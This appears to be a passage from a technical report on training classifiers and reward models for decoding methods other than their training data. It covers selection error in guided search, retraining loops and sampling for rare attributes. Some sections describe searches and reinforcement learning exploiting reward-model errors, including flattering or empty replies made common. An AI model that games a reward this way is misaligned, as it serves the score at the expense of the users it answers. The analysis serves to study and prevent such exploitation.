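In guided search, a classifier is used to select text at every step, whereas a metric that picks a finished translation from a pool is used only once. After a few steps, the classifier's earlier scores have helped select almost all the text it scores. If it was trained only on ordinary outputs, this text is again unlike its training data. This mismatch can be worse than one caused by a change of temperature, because the search moves towards whatever the classifier overrates.

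### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose several candidates are equally good, and a classifier scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. Any single score is right on average. The highest score is not, because the candidate with the luckiest error wins:

| Number of candidates | 1 | 4 | 16 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overrating of the winner | 0 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

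With 16 candidates, the chosen text scores 1.77 points above the average, although choosing it achieved nothing. This is selection error.

Usually the candidates differ in quality. If true quality also has a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 16 candidates scores 2.50 points above average, and half of that gain is real. If the classifier is less accurate on this kind of text, so that its errors have a standard deviation of 2, the winner's score rises to 3.95 above average, but the real gain falls from 1.25 to 0.79. A team that judged the search by the classifier's own scores would prefer the less accurate classifier.

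Scoring the winners again with a second classifier removes the inflation if the two classifiers' errors are independent. Two classifiers trained on the same beam-search completions would probably share many errors, so the second would overrate some of the same texts.

Selection error alone makes a search look better than it is, but it doesn't make the output worse. If every candidate's error comes from the same distribution, the top-scoring candidate is on average at least as good as one picked at random. The search does harm when the classifier makes larger errors on some kinds of text than on others, which is likely if it was trained on only some of those kinds.

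Suppose 12 of the 16 candidates are familiar to the classifier and four are unfamiliar. Its errors average zero on both kinds, but their standard deviation is 0.5 on familiar candidates and 2 on unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar candidates are also half a point worse. They make up a quarter of the pool, but one of them gets the top score about 69% of the time, because large errors produce the most extreme scores. The search's pick is on average 0.34 points worse than a familiar candidate, while a random pick would be only 0.125 points worse. The search therefore favours unfamiliar text even though the classifier doesn't overrate it on average.

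### Wider beams with two kinds of score

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) studies selection error in searches over reasoning steps. With a beam width of k, the search samples k possible next steps for each of k partial solutions, scores all k² results, and keeps the k highest-scoring ones. At width 1, it samples one step after another.

Their analysis assumes that one of n candidates is right and the others are wrong, that the right one is better by Δ, and that all the scores have normal errors of standard deviation σ. The right candidate's score is correct on average. The best score among the wrong ones is too high by about

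σ√(2 ln(n − 1))

when n is large. Setting this equal to Δ gives the largest pool that they expect to be useful:

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

If Δ is twice σ, the limit is about eight candidates, which allows a beam width of 2. The limit grows very quickly as the scores become more accurate, so Dalal and colleagues recommend improving the scorer before widening the beam.

They tested two scorers on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. One was the language model's own perplexity on the text so far, which makes the procedure a coarse version of ordinary beam search, choosing whole reasoning steps instead of tokens. The other was Math-Shepherd, a process reward model that estimates whether the latest step is correct. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly:

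| Language model | Score | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process reward | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Process reward | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Process reward | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

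The process reward model helped all three language models, while perplexity helped none. The size of the effects is less certain. If the results at different widths are treated as independent, the gains from process rewards are about two standard errors each, and the losses from perplexity for Llama and Mistral are between one and one and a half. The experiment also stopped at width 4, so it doesn't show whether process rewards would start to do harm with a wider beam.

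The formula doesn't explain the losses either. It gives the pool size at which the best wrong candidate is expected to outscore the right one, but searching can still be better than not searching beyond that size. With 16 candidates and Δ equal to σ, the formula implies that no beam wider than 1 will help. Yet under the same assumptions, the right candidate has the highest score about 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. The approximation is also inaccurate for small pools. With 15 wrong candidates, it gives an overrating of 2.33σ, when the true figure is 1.74σ.

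If the losses are real, perplexity must sometimes give worse reasoning a better score. That is plausible, because repetition and stock phrases also lower perplexity. Dalal and colleagues looked at 25 biology questions that Mistral answered correctly at width 1 and wrongly at width 4, and found that the wrong solutions consistently scored better. This is weak evidence that perplexity gives worse reasoning better scores, because a search that selects for a score will usually return text with a better score, whether the text is right or wrong.

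In 44.3% of the 2,770 selections in that subject, the top two candidates' scores were within 0.1 of each other. A team can check for such narrow margins without labels. With a small labelled set, it can also compare widths 1 and 2, as Dalal and colleagues recommend, before running a wider search.

### Exact scores for the wrong decoding method

Guided search can fail even when the scores contain no errors. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the score of an unfinished text is exactly the average reward it would receive if the language model completed it by ordinary sampling. Many teams train their process reward models to predict this average because they can estimate it by sampling completions and averaging their rewards.

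Let each text be a string of ten binary digits, and let the language model choose every digit at random. The rewards are:

- 1 for a text that starts with 0 and ends in five 0s
- 0 for any other text that starts with 0
- 0.0625 for every text that starts with 1

A random completion of a text that starts with 0 has a 1 in 32 chance of ending in five 0s, so the exact score of that beginning is 0.03125. The exact score of a text that starts with 1 is 0.0625. These scores stay the same through the fifth digit, because the second through fifth digits don't affect the reward. By the fifth digit there are 16 possible beginnings of each kind, so a beam of width 16 or less fills up with texts that start with 1 and discards the rest. The search returns a text with a reward of 0.0625.

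Sampling with the same scores gets six times the average reward of beam search. If the system picks each digit with a probability proportional to the language model's probability times the score, it starts with 0 a third of the time. In texts that start with 0, the scores rule out every 1 from the sixth digit on, so all of these texts get the full reward. The average reward is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.0625 = 0.375.

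The scores are exact for text that the language model will finish at random, but the search doesn't finish it at random. After choosing 0, it could have got the last five digits right every time. If each score were instead the highest reward possible from a given beginning, even a beam of width 1 would find a text with a reward of 1. Rohatgi and colleagues note that beam search earns higher rewards than sampling in other cases, so the example doesn't show that sampling is generally better.

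Small errors in the scores can add up. In another of their examples, a text is a string of the letters A, B and C, and it passes if it contains no C. Guided sampling with exact scores picks A and B equally often. If the classifier overrates every unfinished text ending in A by 10%, the system picks A 52.4% of the time. In a text of 100 letters, this adds about two As to the expected 50, too few to notice. In a text of 10,000 letters, it adds 238 to the expected 5,000, nearly five standard deviations, and the output hardly overlaps with what exact scores would produce. Every text still passes, so the pass rate would not reveal the problem.

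Testing the classifier on ordinary samples may not reveal a problem either. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which the scores are almost perfect on the language model's own outputs but nearly useless for guiding it. In a version with strings of 20 binary digits, only strings that start with ten 0s have any value, and one of the 1,024 possible endings is worth about a thousand times as much as each of the others. The classifier's scores are exact for the first ten digits but treat all the endings alike. On ordinary samples, the true value exceeds the score by only about 0.1% on average, because the language model writes the most valuable string once in a million attempts. Guidance makes every string start with ten 0s, but the scores then don't help choose the ending. The guided system therefore writes the most valuable string about once in 1,024 attempts, while correct scores would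 produce it half the time.

Their remedy changes only the search. At each step the system can either add a token or delete the last one, with probabilities that depend on the scores, so it can abandon a beginning that scored well only briefly. If the rewards for finished texts are exact, this process approaches the correct distribution even when the scores for unfinished texts are wrong by a constant factor. In an experiment on writing test cases for Python functions, it matched the correct distribution of lengths better than guided sampling without deletion, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2. It is slower, however, and the guarantee requires a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the text's length, counting restarts.

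### How much of the gain survives a different grader?

*To Beam Or Not To Beam* is one of the few papers to measure how far a guided search exploits its own classifier. The study graded outputs with the search discriminator, which was trained only on beam-search text, and with the separate grading discriminator, which no search used. The table shows the percentage of outputs that each discriminator classified as human. All the outputs come from the same language model and differ only in how they were decoded.

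| Decoding | Questions, search discriminator | Questions, grading discriminator | Summaries, search discriminator | Summaries, grading discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 15.2% | 15.0% | 8.6% | 8.4% |
| Reranking complete samples | 20.2% | 17.3% | 11.6% | 9.8% |
| Reranking at every step | 28.1% | 19.3% | 16.6% | 11.2% |
| Tree search | 33.5% | 20.6% | 19.8% | 11.8% |

For generated questions, tree search gains 18.3 points when scored by the search discriminator but 5.6 when scored by the grading discriminator, so about 31% of the apparent improvement remains. The fraction is higher for less aggressive methods, at 33% for reranking at every step and 46% for reranking complete samples, which uses the discriminator only once per text. For summaries, the corresponding figures are 30%, 35% and 47%.

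Tree search is unusually able to exploit the discriminator's errors. It can abandon one beginning and try another. In one example, it dropped a question that started with "What" after 16 steps and started again with "How". It also records the highest score of any continuation it has tried for each beginning, so a single overrated continuation can make a whole branch look good. The search uses the maximum because the discriminator is more accurate on longer texts, so a high score late in a text should count for more than a low one early on.

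The lost 69% could overstate or understate selection error. The grading discriminator had seen outputs from these searches, labelled as machine text, and might reject them for harmless quirks, which would make the real improvement look too small. But it started as a copy of the search discriminator and could have kept some of its blind spots, which would make the improvement look too large.

Three professional English speakers rated summaries from 1 to 5. Replacing beam search with discriminator-guided tree search raised ratings for coherence from 3.1 to 3.5 and relevance from 3.2 to 3.6, but lowered ratings for factual consistency with the source from 3.9 to 3.4. Fluency ratings fell from 4.1 to 3.8, but this difference was not statistically significant. A discriminator can learn what human summaries look like without learning to check facts, so using one to guide the search does little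 to prevent factual errors in fluent text.

### Retraining on what the search finds

An obvious response is to collect the outputs of the guided search, label them, and train the classifier again. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020), in *Discriminative Adversarial Search for Abstractive Summarization*, tested this on summaries. They trained a discriminator on human summaries and a language model's summaries, including every unfinished beginning of each, and then used it in a beam search that ranked partial texts by

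log P(text) + α · log D(text)

where P is the language model's probability, D is the discriminator's probability that the text is human, and α sets how strongly the discriminator steers. To save time, the discriminator scored only the ten most probable candidates at each step.

They generated new summaries with the guided search, retrained the discriminator to tell these from human summaries, and repeated the process until the results stopped changing. The language model stayed fixed.

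The main experiment used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail (CNN/DM), with α = 1. Another experiment used TL;DR, a collection of social media posts with short summaries. In that experiment, the language model was trained only on news and the discriminator was trained on TL;DR. The first four rows of the table give differences from human summaries, so values nearer zero are better. The last two rows measure overlap with a human summary, so higher values are better.

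| Measure | CNN/DM, no discriminator | CNN/DM, trained once | CNN/DM, retrained | TL;DR, no discriminator | TL;DR, trained once | TL;DR, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess length, in tokens | 45.57 | 29.75 | 16.81 | 13.11 | 10.76 | 2.72 |
| Shortfall in new words, in points | 8.58 | 6.05 | 6.69 | 30.16 | 19.68 | 19.05 |
| Shortfall in new three-word sequences | 7.98 | 2.80 | 2.59 | 5.69 | 4.58 | 1.01 |
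| Excess repeated three-word sequences | 6.88 | 4.60 | 2.40 | 3.77 | 5.05 | 1.33 |
| ROUGE-1 | 42.98 | 42.90 | 44.05 | 18.76 | 18.19 | 19.76 |
| BLEU-1 | 34.46 | 35.69 | 35.94 | 17.14 | 15.41 | 17.59 |

A "new" word or sequence is one that doesn't occur in the source article. (The paper's text describes the retrained TL;DR summaries as 2.72 tokens shorter than human ones, but by its own definition of the measure they are longer.)

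On the news articles, the discriminator trained once made the summaries more like human ones in length, novelty and repetition, but left ROUGE-1 almost unchanged. Retraining it cut the excess length by another 13 tokens and raised ROUGE-1 by more than a point. Only the shortfall in new words got slightly worse, from 6.05 to 6.69 points.

The TL;DR results support retraining more strongly. With the discriminator trained once, the summaries repeated themselves more and overlapped less with the human ones than summaries generated without a discriminator. After retraining, they were better than the unguided summaries on every measure in the table. One would expect this if the search had found faults that were rare in the original training summaries, and the discriminator learned to recognise them only after it had seen them.

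Retraining also helped when the discriminator had too much influence. In preliminary tests with a smaller language model, BLEU-1 was 27.70 without a discriminator. With α set to 5, a discriminator trained once lowered it to 24.26, and retraining brought it back to 27.47. Lowering α to 1 worked better, giving 28.38 before retraining and 29.25 after. A team that sees quality fall under guidance should try weaker guidance as well as new training data.

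This evidence has two gaps. The retrained discriminator had more training as well as different data, and Scialom and colleagues report no comparison with a discriminator given the same amount of extra training on unguided summaries. They also used no human raters, so the results can't show whether retraining prevents the loss of factual consistency that the raters of the tree-search summaries noticed.

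*To Beam Or Not To Beam* includes ratings of a retrained system, but its language model was also trained on the guided outputs. With tree search, its summaries scored 3.9 for factual consistency, the same as the baseline with beam search, while coherence rose to 3.9 and relevance to 4.2. Because both models changed, the ratings don't show how much of the recovery came from the discriminator.

Retraining took only about 500 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, with 300 spent generating the summaries and 200 spent training. The original training had also taken about 500 minutes, so retraining roughly doubled the total time.

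### A method borrowed from imitation learning

This procedure closely resembles DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed in 2011 for systems that learn by imitating an expert. A car trained only on an expert's driving never learns to recover from drifting towards the kerb, because the expert doesn't drift. In DAgger, the learner drives, the expert gives the right action for each situation, and the learner trains on those situations together with all the earlier ones. In guided search, the texts that the search reaches correspond to the situations, and their labels correspond to the expert's corrections.

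Discriminative Adversarial Search replaces the earlier machine text in the classifier's training data with the latest guided summaries each round, whereas DAgger would keep both. This is risky if the classifier must also score ordinary outputs, because it might lose its ability to detect their faults.

Labels also take much less work to get for a discriminator than for most other classifiers. Every output of the search is machine text, so its label is known in advance. For a toxicity classifier, someone has to read the new outputs in every round. A team might reduce this reading by labeling the outputs with an existing reward model, as more recent work does.

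In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a value model to predict the eventual reward of an unfinished text. They sampled four replies to each prompt at T = 0.7, scored them with a reward model, and trained the value model to predict each reply's final score from every point in it. They then used the value model to guide the sampling of new replies and trained it again on those. For dialogue, the average reward from a guided beam search was 2.82 after one round of training, 3.1 after two and 3.15 after three. For summaries, a second round raised the average only from 4.25 to 4.3.

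In these tests, the same reward model supplied both the training labels and the final scores. The value model may have become better at predicting those scores while the search also became better at exploiting the reward model's errors. As a check, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare their method's dialogue replies with unguided ones, and it preferred theirs 77.5% of the time. Two existing methods, which train a value model only on ordinary samples, were preferred over unguided replies 64.9% and 68.5% of the time. But those methods also differed in other ways, and GPT-4 didn't judge the new method without its second round, so it's unclear how much retraining contributed. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, and most of the benefit came by the second.

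In *MAVIS*, Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) use a similar loop with a separate value model for each goal, such as helpfulness or humour. To create training data, the system starts a reply, splits it at random points into several continuations, and labels each partial reply with the average reward of the full replies that continue it. They prove that repeated retraining never makes the guided system worse, but the proof assumes exact values and a simplified setting, conditions that a value model trained on a finite number of samples won't meet. They can also subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, which limits how unfamiliar the text becomes.

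In the example with ten binary digits, every text that starts with 0 earns a reward of 1 under guided sampling, so a value model retrained on those samples would score that beginning at 1 instead of 0.03125. Beam search would then choose that beginning, even with a width of 1. But the guided samples contain no texts that start with 0 and go wrong later, so the team would have to keep the original samples to teach the value model which endings to avoid.

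If the team had instead retrained on the outputs of the guided beam search, it would have made no progress. With a beam width of 16 or less, all of those outputs start with 1, so the value model would never be trained on examples of how well a text that starts with 0 can turn out.

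## Which outputs should the training set contain?

Any team collecting labels for a classifier can either match the training set to the outputs it will score or collect a wider range of outputs than the classifier's current use requires. A team retraining a value model faces this choice when it decides between search results and ordinary samples.

### Matching or breadth

The argument for matching the training set to the sampled text that the model will score is that the team labels only the kind of text that users see, and held-out data gives an unbiased estimate of the model's error in use.

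The argument for a broad training set is that decoding settings change. Suppose that at temperature T = 1 a model starts a reply with an insult 5% of the time and a greeting 95% of the time. At T = 0.5, the insult's probability falls to 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.95²), or 0.28%. A thousand samples therefore contain about three insults at T = 0.5, compared with about 50 at T = 1. If the product later moves to T = 1, or lets customers choose the temperature, a classifier trained on the T = 0.5 samples will have had very few examples of the insults it needs to detect.

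Plain samples are only a partial substitute for matched ones. Suppose a nucleus sampler keeps 98% of the probability at every step. A plain sample of 200 tokens then has less than a 2% chance of containing only tokens that the nucleus sampler could have chosen. The total variation distance between the two distributions is therefore at least 0.98, even though a typical plain sample has only about four tokens from outside the nucleus. Those four tokens probably matter little to a toxicity classifier, but a discriminator may depend on them.

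If the decoding settings are known and unlikely to change, most of the labels should go to samples generated with those settings. Labeling samples from a broader range of settings helps guard against a change, but it gives up whatever the same labels would have added on samples from the expected settings.

### The case for beam-search data

Reproducibility is a reason to choose beam search mainly when a team can't share the texts themselves. Beam search gives the same completions every time for the same model, prompts and settings, so another team can rebuild the data set from a short description. Recording the sampler's random seed makes sampled completions almost as reproducible. If the team can share the texts, a saved file of samples is just as fixed, and the labels apply to the texts however the model produced them.

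Beam search finds some of the most likely outputs. Training on these helps when answers are very short, but not when replies are long and sampled, because they are then a negligible share of what users receive. Beam-search outputs are also the right training data for a classifier that will filter a translation system's beam-search output, provided they were generated with the same beam width and length rules that the system uses.

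The best argument for beam-search data concerns reinforcement learning, where an overrated output that starts out likely needs less of a push to become common. In the common form of training that penalises departures from the original model, the ideal end point is

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose all replies are equally good, β is 0.1, and the reward model overrates LLaMA-7B's empty reply, with its average probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, by one point. Training would multiply its odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and 71% of replies would end up empty. A particular paragraph with an original probability of 10⁻⁸⁰ would have to be overrated by more than 18 points to become as common. Errors on the likeliest single texts are therefore unusually dangerous, and beam search is a direct way to look for those texts.

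The same formula applies to whole categories of text. If 1% of ordinary replies flatter the user and the reward model overrates flattery by one point, training would make 99.6% of replies flattering. Beam search may return no flattering replies, in which case its completions can't reveal the error. Training usually stops well short of this end point, but the comparison still holds. The training set for a reinforcement learning reward model should contain some beam-search completions, to help it catch empty replies, stock phrases and loops, but many more samples. The completions should come from the current model, because its most likely output changes during training.

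### What to collect for each use

| Use | Outputs to collect | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering single samples | Samples from the deployed system, spread over many prompts, with extra examples of rare attributes | Rare failures, and later changes to the decoding settings |
| Best-of-n | Several samples per prompt from the deployed sampler, including comparisons between good ones | Rare texts that the classifier overrates, especially if n grows |
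| Step-by-step steering | Unfinished texts that the search reaches, labelled by how the system would finish them, plus ordinary samples | New faults that a stronger or wider search finds |
| Reinforcement learning | Fresh samples from the changing model, with older samples and a few beam-search completions | Errors that training exploits before the next collection |
| Unknown or several decoders | Samples at several temperatures and truncation settings, plus some greedy and beam-search text | Lower accuracy on each setting, and decoders or models missing from the mixture |

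These recommendations are based partly on the arithmetic above and partly on experiments that changed something other than the decoding method. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning need the most explanation.

In best-of-n, the reward model mostly has to choose between good samples. Random pairs provide little training for this, because only 1% of them have both replies in the best tenth of the generating model's output. A common way to build preference data is to sample N replies to a prompt and pair the best with a random one of the others. With N = 16, this raises that share to about 5%, but it nearly eliminates pairs of poor replies. Both replies are below the median in 25% of pairs when N is 2, but in only one pair in 65,536 when N is 16.

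Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model learns from such pairs. In their simplest case, the rejected reply is an independent draw from the same base distribution. If every individual reply is rare, their result reduces to

learned reward ≈ (N − 1) × ln F + constant

where F is the share of the base distribution that is no better than the reply. Take one reply that beats 90% of the base distribution and another that beats 80%. With N = 2 the learned rewards differ by 0.12, so the model gives the better reply a 53% chance of winning a comparison. With N = 16 the difference is 1.77 and the chance is 85%. If only 1% of the base distribution lay between the two replies, with F at 0.81 and 0.80, the chance would be 55% even with N = 16.

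Pukdee and colleagues recommend a base distribution that produces many replies that fall between those whose comparison will matter in use. Near-duplicates from one beam are unlikely to fall between the replies in a pool of varied samples. They also recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a smaller N when generating replies is the bottleneck.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but not always for reinforcement learning. Data for reinforcement learning also has to cover the ordinary replies that the policy produces early in training, so a training set that compares only excellent replies would be a poor fit.

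*Chasing the Tail* (2025) includes a direct test of matched data for reinforcement learning. The experiment trained reward models on pairs of replies sampled at T = 1 from Qwen3-8B-Base, the model about to be trained, or on pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, or on both. GPT-4.1 chose the better reply in each pair. After reinforcement learning, the results were:

| Source of the reward model's training pairs | Win rate | HealthBench score |
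|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | 26.8% | 0.3036 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.2798 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.3032 |

Matched pairs beat the stronger model's pairs on both win rate and HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. Adding the stronger model's pairs to the matched ones raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score. *Chasing the Tail* suggests that the extra pairs taught the reward model superficial features that score well with a language-model judge. That is plausible, because GPT-4.1 also judged the win rates, but the higher win rate could also reflect a real improvement that HealthBench doesn't measure. The experiment changed the model that wrote the replies, not the decoding method, so it is only indirect evidence against beam-search data.

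A matched set also goes out of date as the model changes. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) attributes many reward errors to narrow preference data, which can lead a reward model to give high scores to unfamiliar outputs that the language model then learns to produce. This is why the recommendations in the table include fresh samples during training.

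### Rare attributes

Matched samples are least efficient when the attribute is rare. If 1% of outputs have it, 1,000 labelled samples contain about 10 positives (outputs with the attribute). That is very few to train on, and not enough to measure recall, the share of positives that the classifier catches. The standard error of a measured recall is

√(recall × (1 − recall) / number of positives)

If a classifier's recall is 0.8 and the test set contains 10 positives, the standard error of the measured recall is 0.13. A classifier that catches eight of the ten could plausibly have a true recall anywhere from 0.44 to 0.97. With 200 positives the standard error falls to 0.03, but if 1% of outputs are positive, finding that many by random sampling means labelling about 20,000 outputs.

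Developers usually search for positives to include in the training set. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for a moderation classifier. In each of three rounds, the current classifier scored 500,000 texts from OpenAI's production traffic, and the team selected about 2,000 to label. It chose some at random, some because they scored high for an unwanted category, and some because they scored near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

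| Category | Share of random selection | Share of targeted selection | Positives in 2,000 random texts | Positives in 2,000 targeted texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 10 | 198 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 2 | 37 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 1 | 13 |

After three rounds, targeted selection improved the classifier more than random selection in every category. The exact size of the gains for the rarest categories is uncertain because the validation set had about 5,500 production texts, and a random set of that size would contain only about five examples of self-harm.

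A search changes which positives the team sees as well as how many. Suppose half of all insults are blunt and half are subtle, and the search finds 90% of the blunt ones but only 10% of the subtle ones. Nine in ten of the insults it finds are blunt. A new classifier that catches 95% of blunt insults and 40% of subtle ones would have a recall of 89.5% on the insults from the search, but 67.5% on all insults.

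Enrichment also distorts precision, the share of flagged texts that really have the attribute. A classifier that catches 90% of positives and wrongly flags 1% of negatives has a precision of 99% on a test set that is half positives, but only 0.9% if one text in 10,000 is positive. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) found a similar failure in classifying pairs of texts, where 99.99% of realistic pairs may have the same label. State-of-the-art models trained on artificially balanced data had an average precision of only 2.4% on realistic test data. Training on pairs the model was uncertain about gave significantly better results, so the problem was partly how the balanced data had been chosen, and a balanced training set can still be useful.

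A team should therefore enrich the training set but keep a test set of random outputs from the deployed system. Oversampling test outputs that an existing classifier flags, and then correcting for the selection, saves fewer labels than one might expect. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 outputs are positive, and the existing classifier flags 2,000 outputs, including 800 of the positives. The team labels 500 flagged outputs and 1,500 unflagged ones. It can estimate the number of missed positives only from the unflagged sample, which contains about three positives, each standing for 65 in the full collection, so the estimate is very uncertain. The standard error of the classifier's estimated recall is 0.09, the same as from labeling 2,000 random outputs.

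### Mixtures and small matched samples

When a team can't match the scored distribution completely, including some of it still gives a guarantee. If a share α of the training distribution comes from the scored distribution,

training error = α × scored error + (1 − α) × error on the rest

so the scored error is at most the training error divided by α. "Training error" again means the error that a held-out part of the mixture would reveal. With a half share of matched text and a training error of 2%, the scored error is at most 4%. With equal shares from five decoders, the error on any one of them is at most five times the average. A set of long beam-search completions has an α close to zero for sampled text and gives no useful guarantee. The discriminators trained on mixed decoding methods fit this pattern, since they avoided the worst failures but sometimes lost accuracy compared with matched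 training.

The OpenAI experiments measured what matched text adds to a large unmatched set. The team started with about 90,000 public examples, added 69,000 synthetic ones, and then added 60,000 labelled production texts. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve on production text, where 1 is perfect:

| Training data | Sexual content | Hateful content | Violence | Self-harm |
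|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.698 | 0.417 | 0.490 | 0.063 |
| Public and synthetic | 0.726 | 0.551 | 0.532 | 0.086 |
| Public, synthetic and production | 0.943 | 0.843 | 0.640 | 0.621 |

The production texts improved all four scores more than the synthetic texts had, although there were fewer of them. Markov and colleagues also warn that public data can reduce accuracy once a team has enough matched data. One version of their classifier gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because many of its hateful training examples were tweets. Beam-search loops and stock phrases could mislead a classifier in the same way. But the public texts differed from production traffic in source, length and format, so matched data would probably help less when only the decoding method differs.

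Much smaller matched samples can also help. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on about 8,000 synthetic texts to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, then trained them further on a few labelled examples from the real data sets used for testing. Their online summary reports that 32 examples raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that 256 raised it above 0.97. The paper plots these results and describes the improvement from 32 examples as significant. Even with 256 real examples, probes trained first on the synthetic texts did better than probes trained on the real examples alone.

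Training order may matter. In one study of probes, pooling the synthetic and real examples, with each real one repeated five times, worked no better than training on the synthetic examples first and the real ones afterwards, and it worked worse for one type of probe. Even with the repetition, 32 real examples would make up only about 2% of the pool. By analogy, a team with a beam-search set and a few hundred labelled samples could train on the beam-search set first and then on the samples. Nobody seems to have tested this for a change of decoding method, and the probe study used mostly user messages and dialogues rather than outputs from a known decoder.

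Collecting 32 examples may also be harder than it sounds when the attribute is rare. Half of the real examples in the probe study were high-stakes, so a similar set of 32 would need 16 positives. At a 1% rate, a team would have to read about 1,600 random outputs to find them. A probe with a high AUROC can also be a weak filter. Before the extra training, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the others. If 1% of conversations were high-stakes, about 70% of the conversations it flagged would be false positives.

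### When matching is expensive

Training on data that matches what a classifier will score can cost far more than labeling that data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe trained only on short inputs missed 87.88% of attacks hidden in very long ones. Adding long inputs to the training data reduced this to 1.34%, but training cost 22 times as much because activations for inputs of up to a million tokens don't fit in the accelerators' memory.

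A different probe design recovered most of the benefit without long training inputs. It uses the highest-scoring parts of the text instead of an average over all of it, so a long document doesn't dilute the signal from a short attack. It missed 4.76% of the long attacks. The overall test error, which weights false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, was 3.53% for the first probe, 2.38% for the same design with long training inputs, and 2.53% for the new design. A team looking only at overall error would have seen a modest difference between the first two probes and could have overlooked the missed attacks.

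These probes read user inputs, so the experiment tests the effect of length, not decoding. Matching the decoding method rarely takes as much computing, because drawing one sample takes less than running a beam search of width 5 or 10. Reasoning models could be an exception, since their sampled outputs can be very long. A team that trains on shorter completions to save money should at least test the classifier on full-length samples and report those results separately.

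## Can an existing beam-search training set be tested and corrected?

A team that already has thousands of labelled beam-search completions can test how well its classifier works on sampled text by labelling a few hundred samples. This will usually reveal a serious problem if there is one. Fixing the problem without new labels is much harder, because no calculation can supply the texts that beam search never returned.

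### Labelling some samples

The simplest test is to draw outputs at random from the deployed system, label a few hundred, and measure the classifier's error rate. In the earlier invented example, a classifier of factual errors was wrong about 3.4% of beam-search text and 18.8% of the sampled text it scored. With 300 labelled samples, the standard error of the 18.8% estimate is about 2.3 points, so the team would almost certainly detect the gap.

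The team should also label new beam-search completions for the same prompts, shuffled in with the samples, without telling annotators which decoding method produced each one. Then a difference in error between the two groups can't come from different prompts or from annotators who have become stricter since the original labelling.

A test of this size can miss rare failures. An error that affects 1% of outputs has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of not appearing in 300 samples. For a rare attribute, 300 samples will also contain too few positives to measure recall.

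### Training decoder against test decoder

With more labelled samples, the team can train one classifier on beam-search text and another on sampled text, then test each on both kinds. The results form a table like the ones for discriminators and toxicity classifiers above, with a row for each training set and a column for each test set.

The effect of the mismatch is the difference within a column, where the test set stays the same. Differences along a row also depend on how hard each test set is. After training on beam-search text, for example, HateBERT's AUROC was 0.20 lower on samples than on beam-search text, but the choice of training text accounts for only 0.15 of that drop, because even a classifier trained on samples didn't score perfectly on them. The training sets should be equal in size, or the larger one will have an advantage. The table can't show problems with decoding settings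 that the team left out of it.

### Calibration by decoder

A classifier is calibrated if about 70% of the outputs it scores near 0.7 have the attribute, and likewise for other scores. The team should check this separately for each decoder, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out when the outputs are pooled. If 50 samples score near 0.7 and only 20 have the attribute, the scores are clearly too high for samples, since a calibrated classifier would lead us to expect 35, with a standard deviation of about 3. The equivalent check for a reward model uses pairs of sampled replies. When two rewards differ by one point, annotators should prefer the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time.

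A well-calibrated classifier can still be useless. If 5% of outputs have the attribute, a classifier that scores every output 0.05 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate the outputs that have the attribute from those that don't.

### Can another classifier tell the two sets apart?

The team can also train a second classifier to tell beam-search completions from samples, which requires no attribute labels. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard version of this test. It trains a classifier on half of the data and measures accuracy on the other half, then shuffles the source labels many times to see how often chance alone gives an accuracy that high. For text, all outputs for the same prompt should go in the same half so the classifier can't gain accuracy by remembering prompts.

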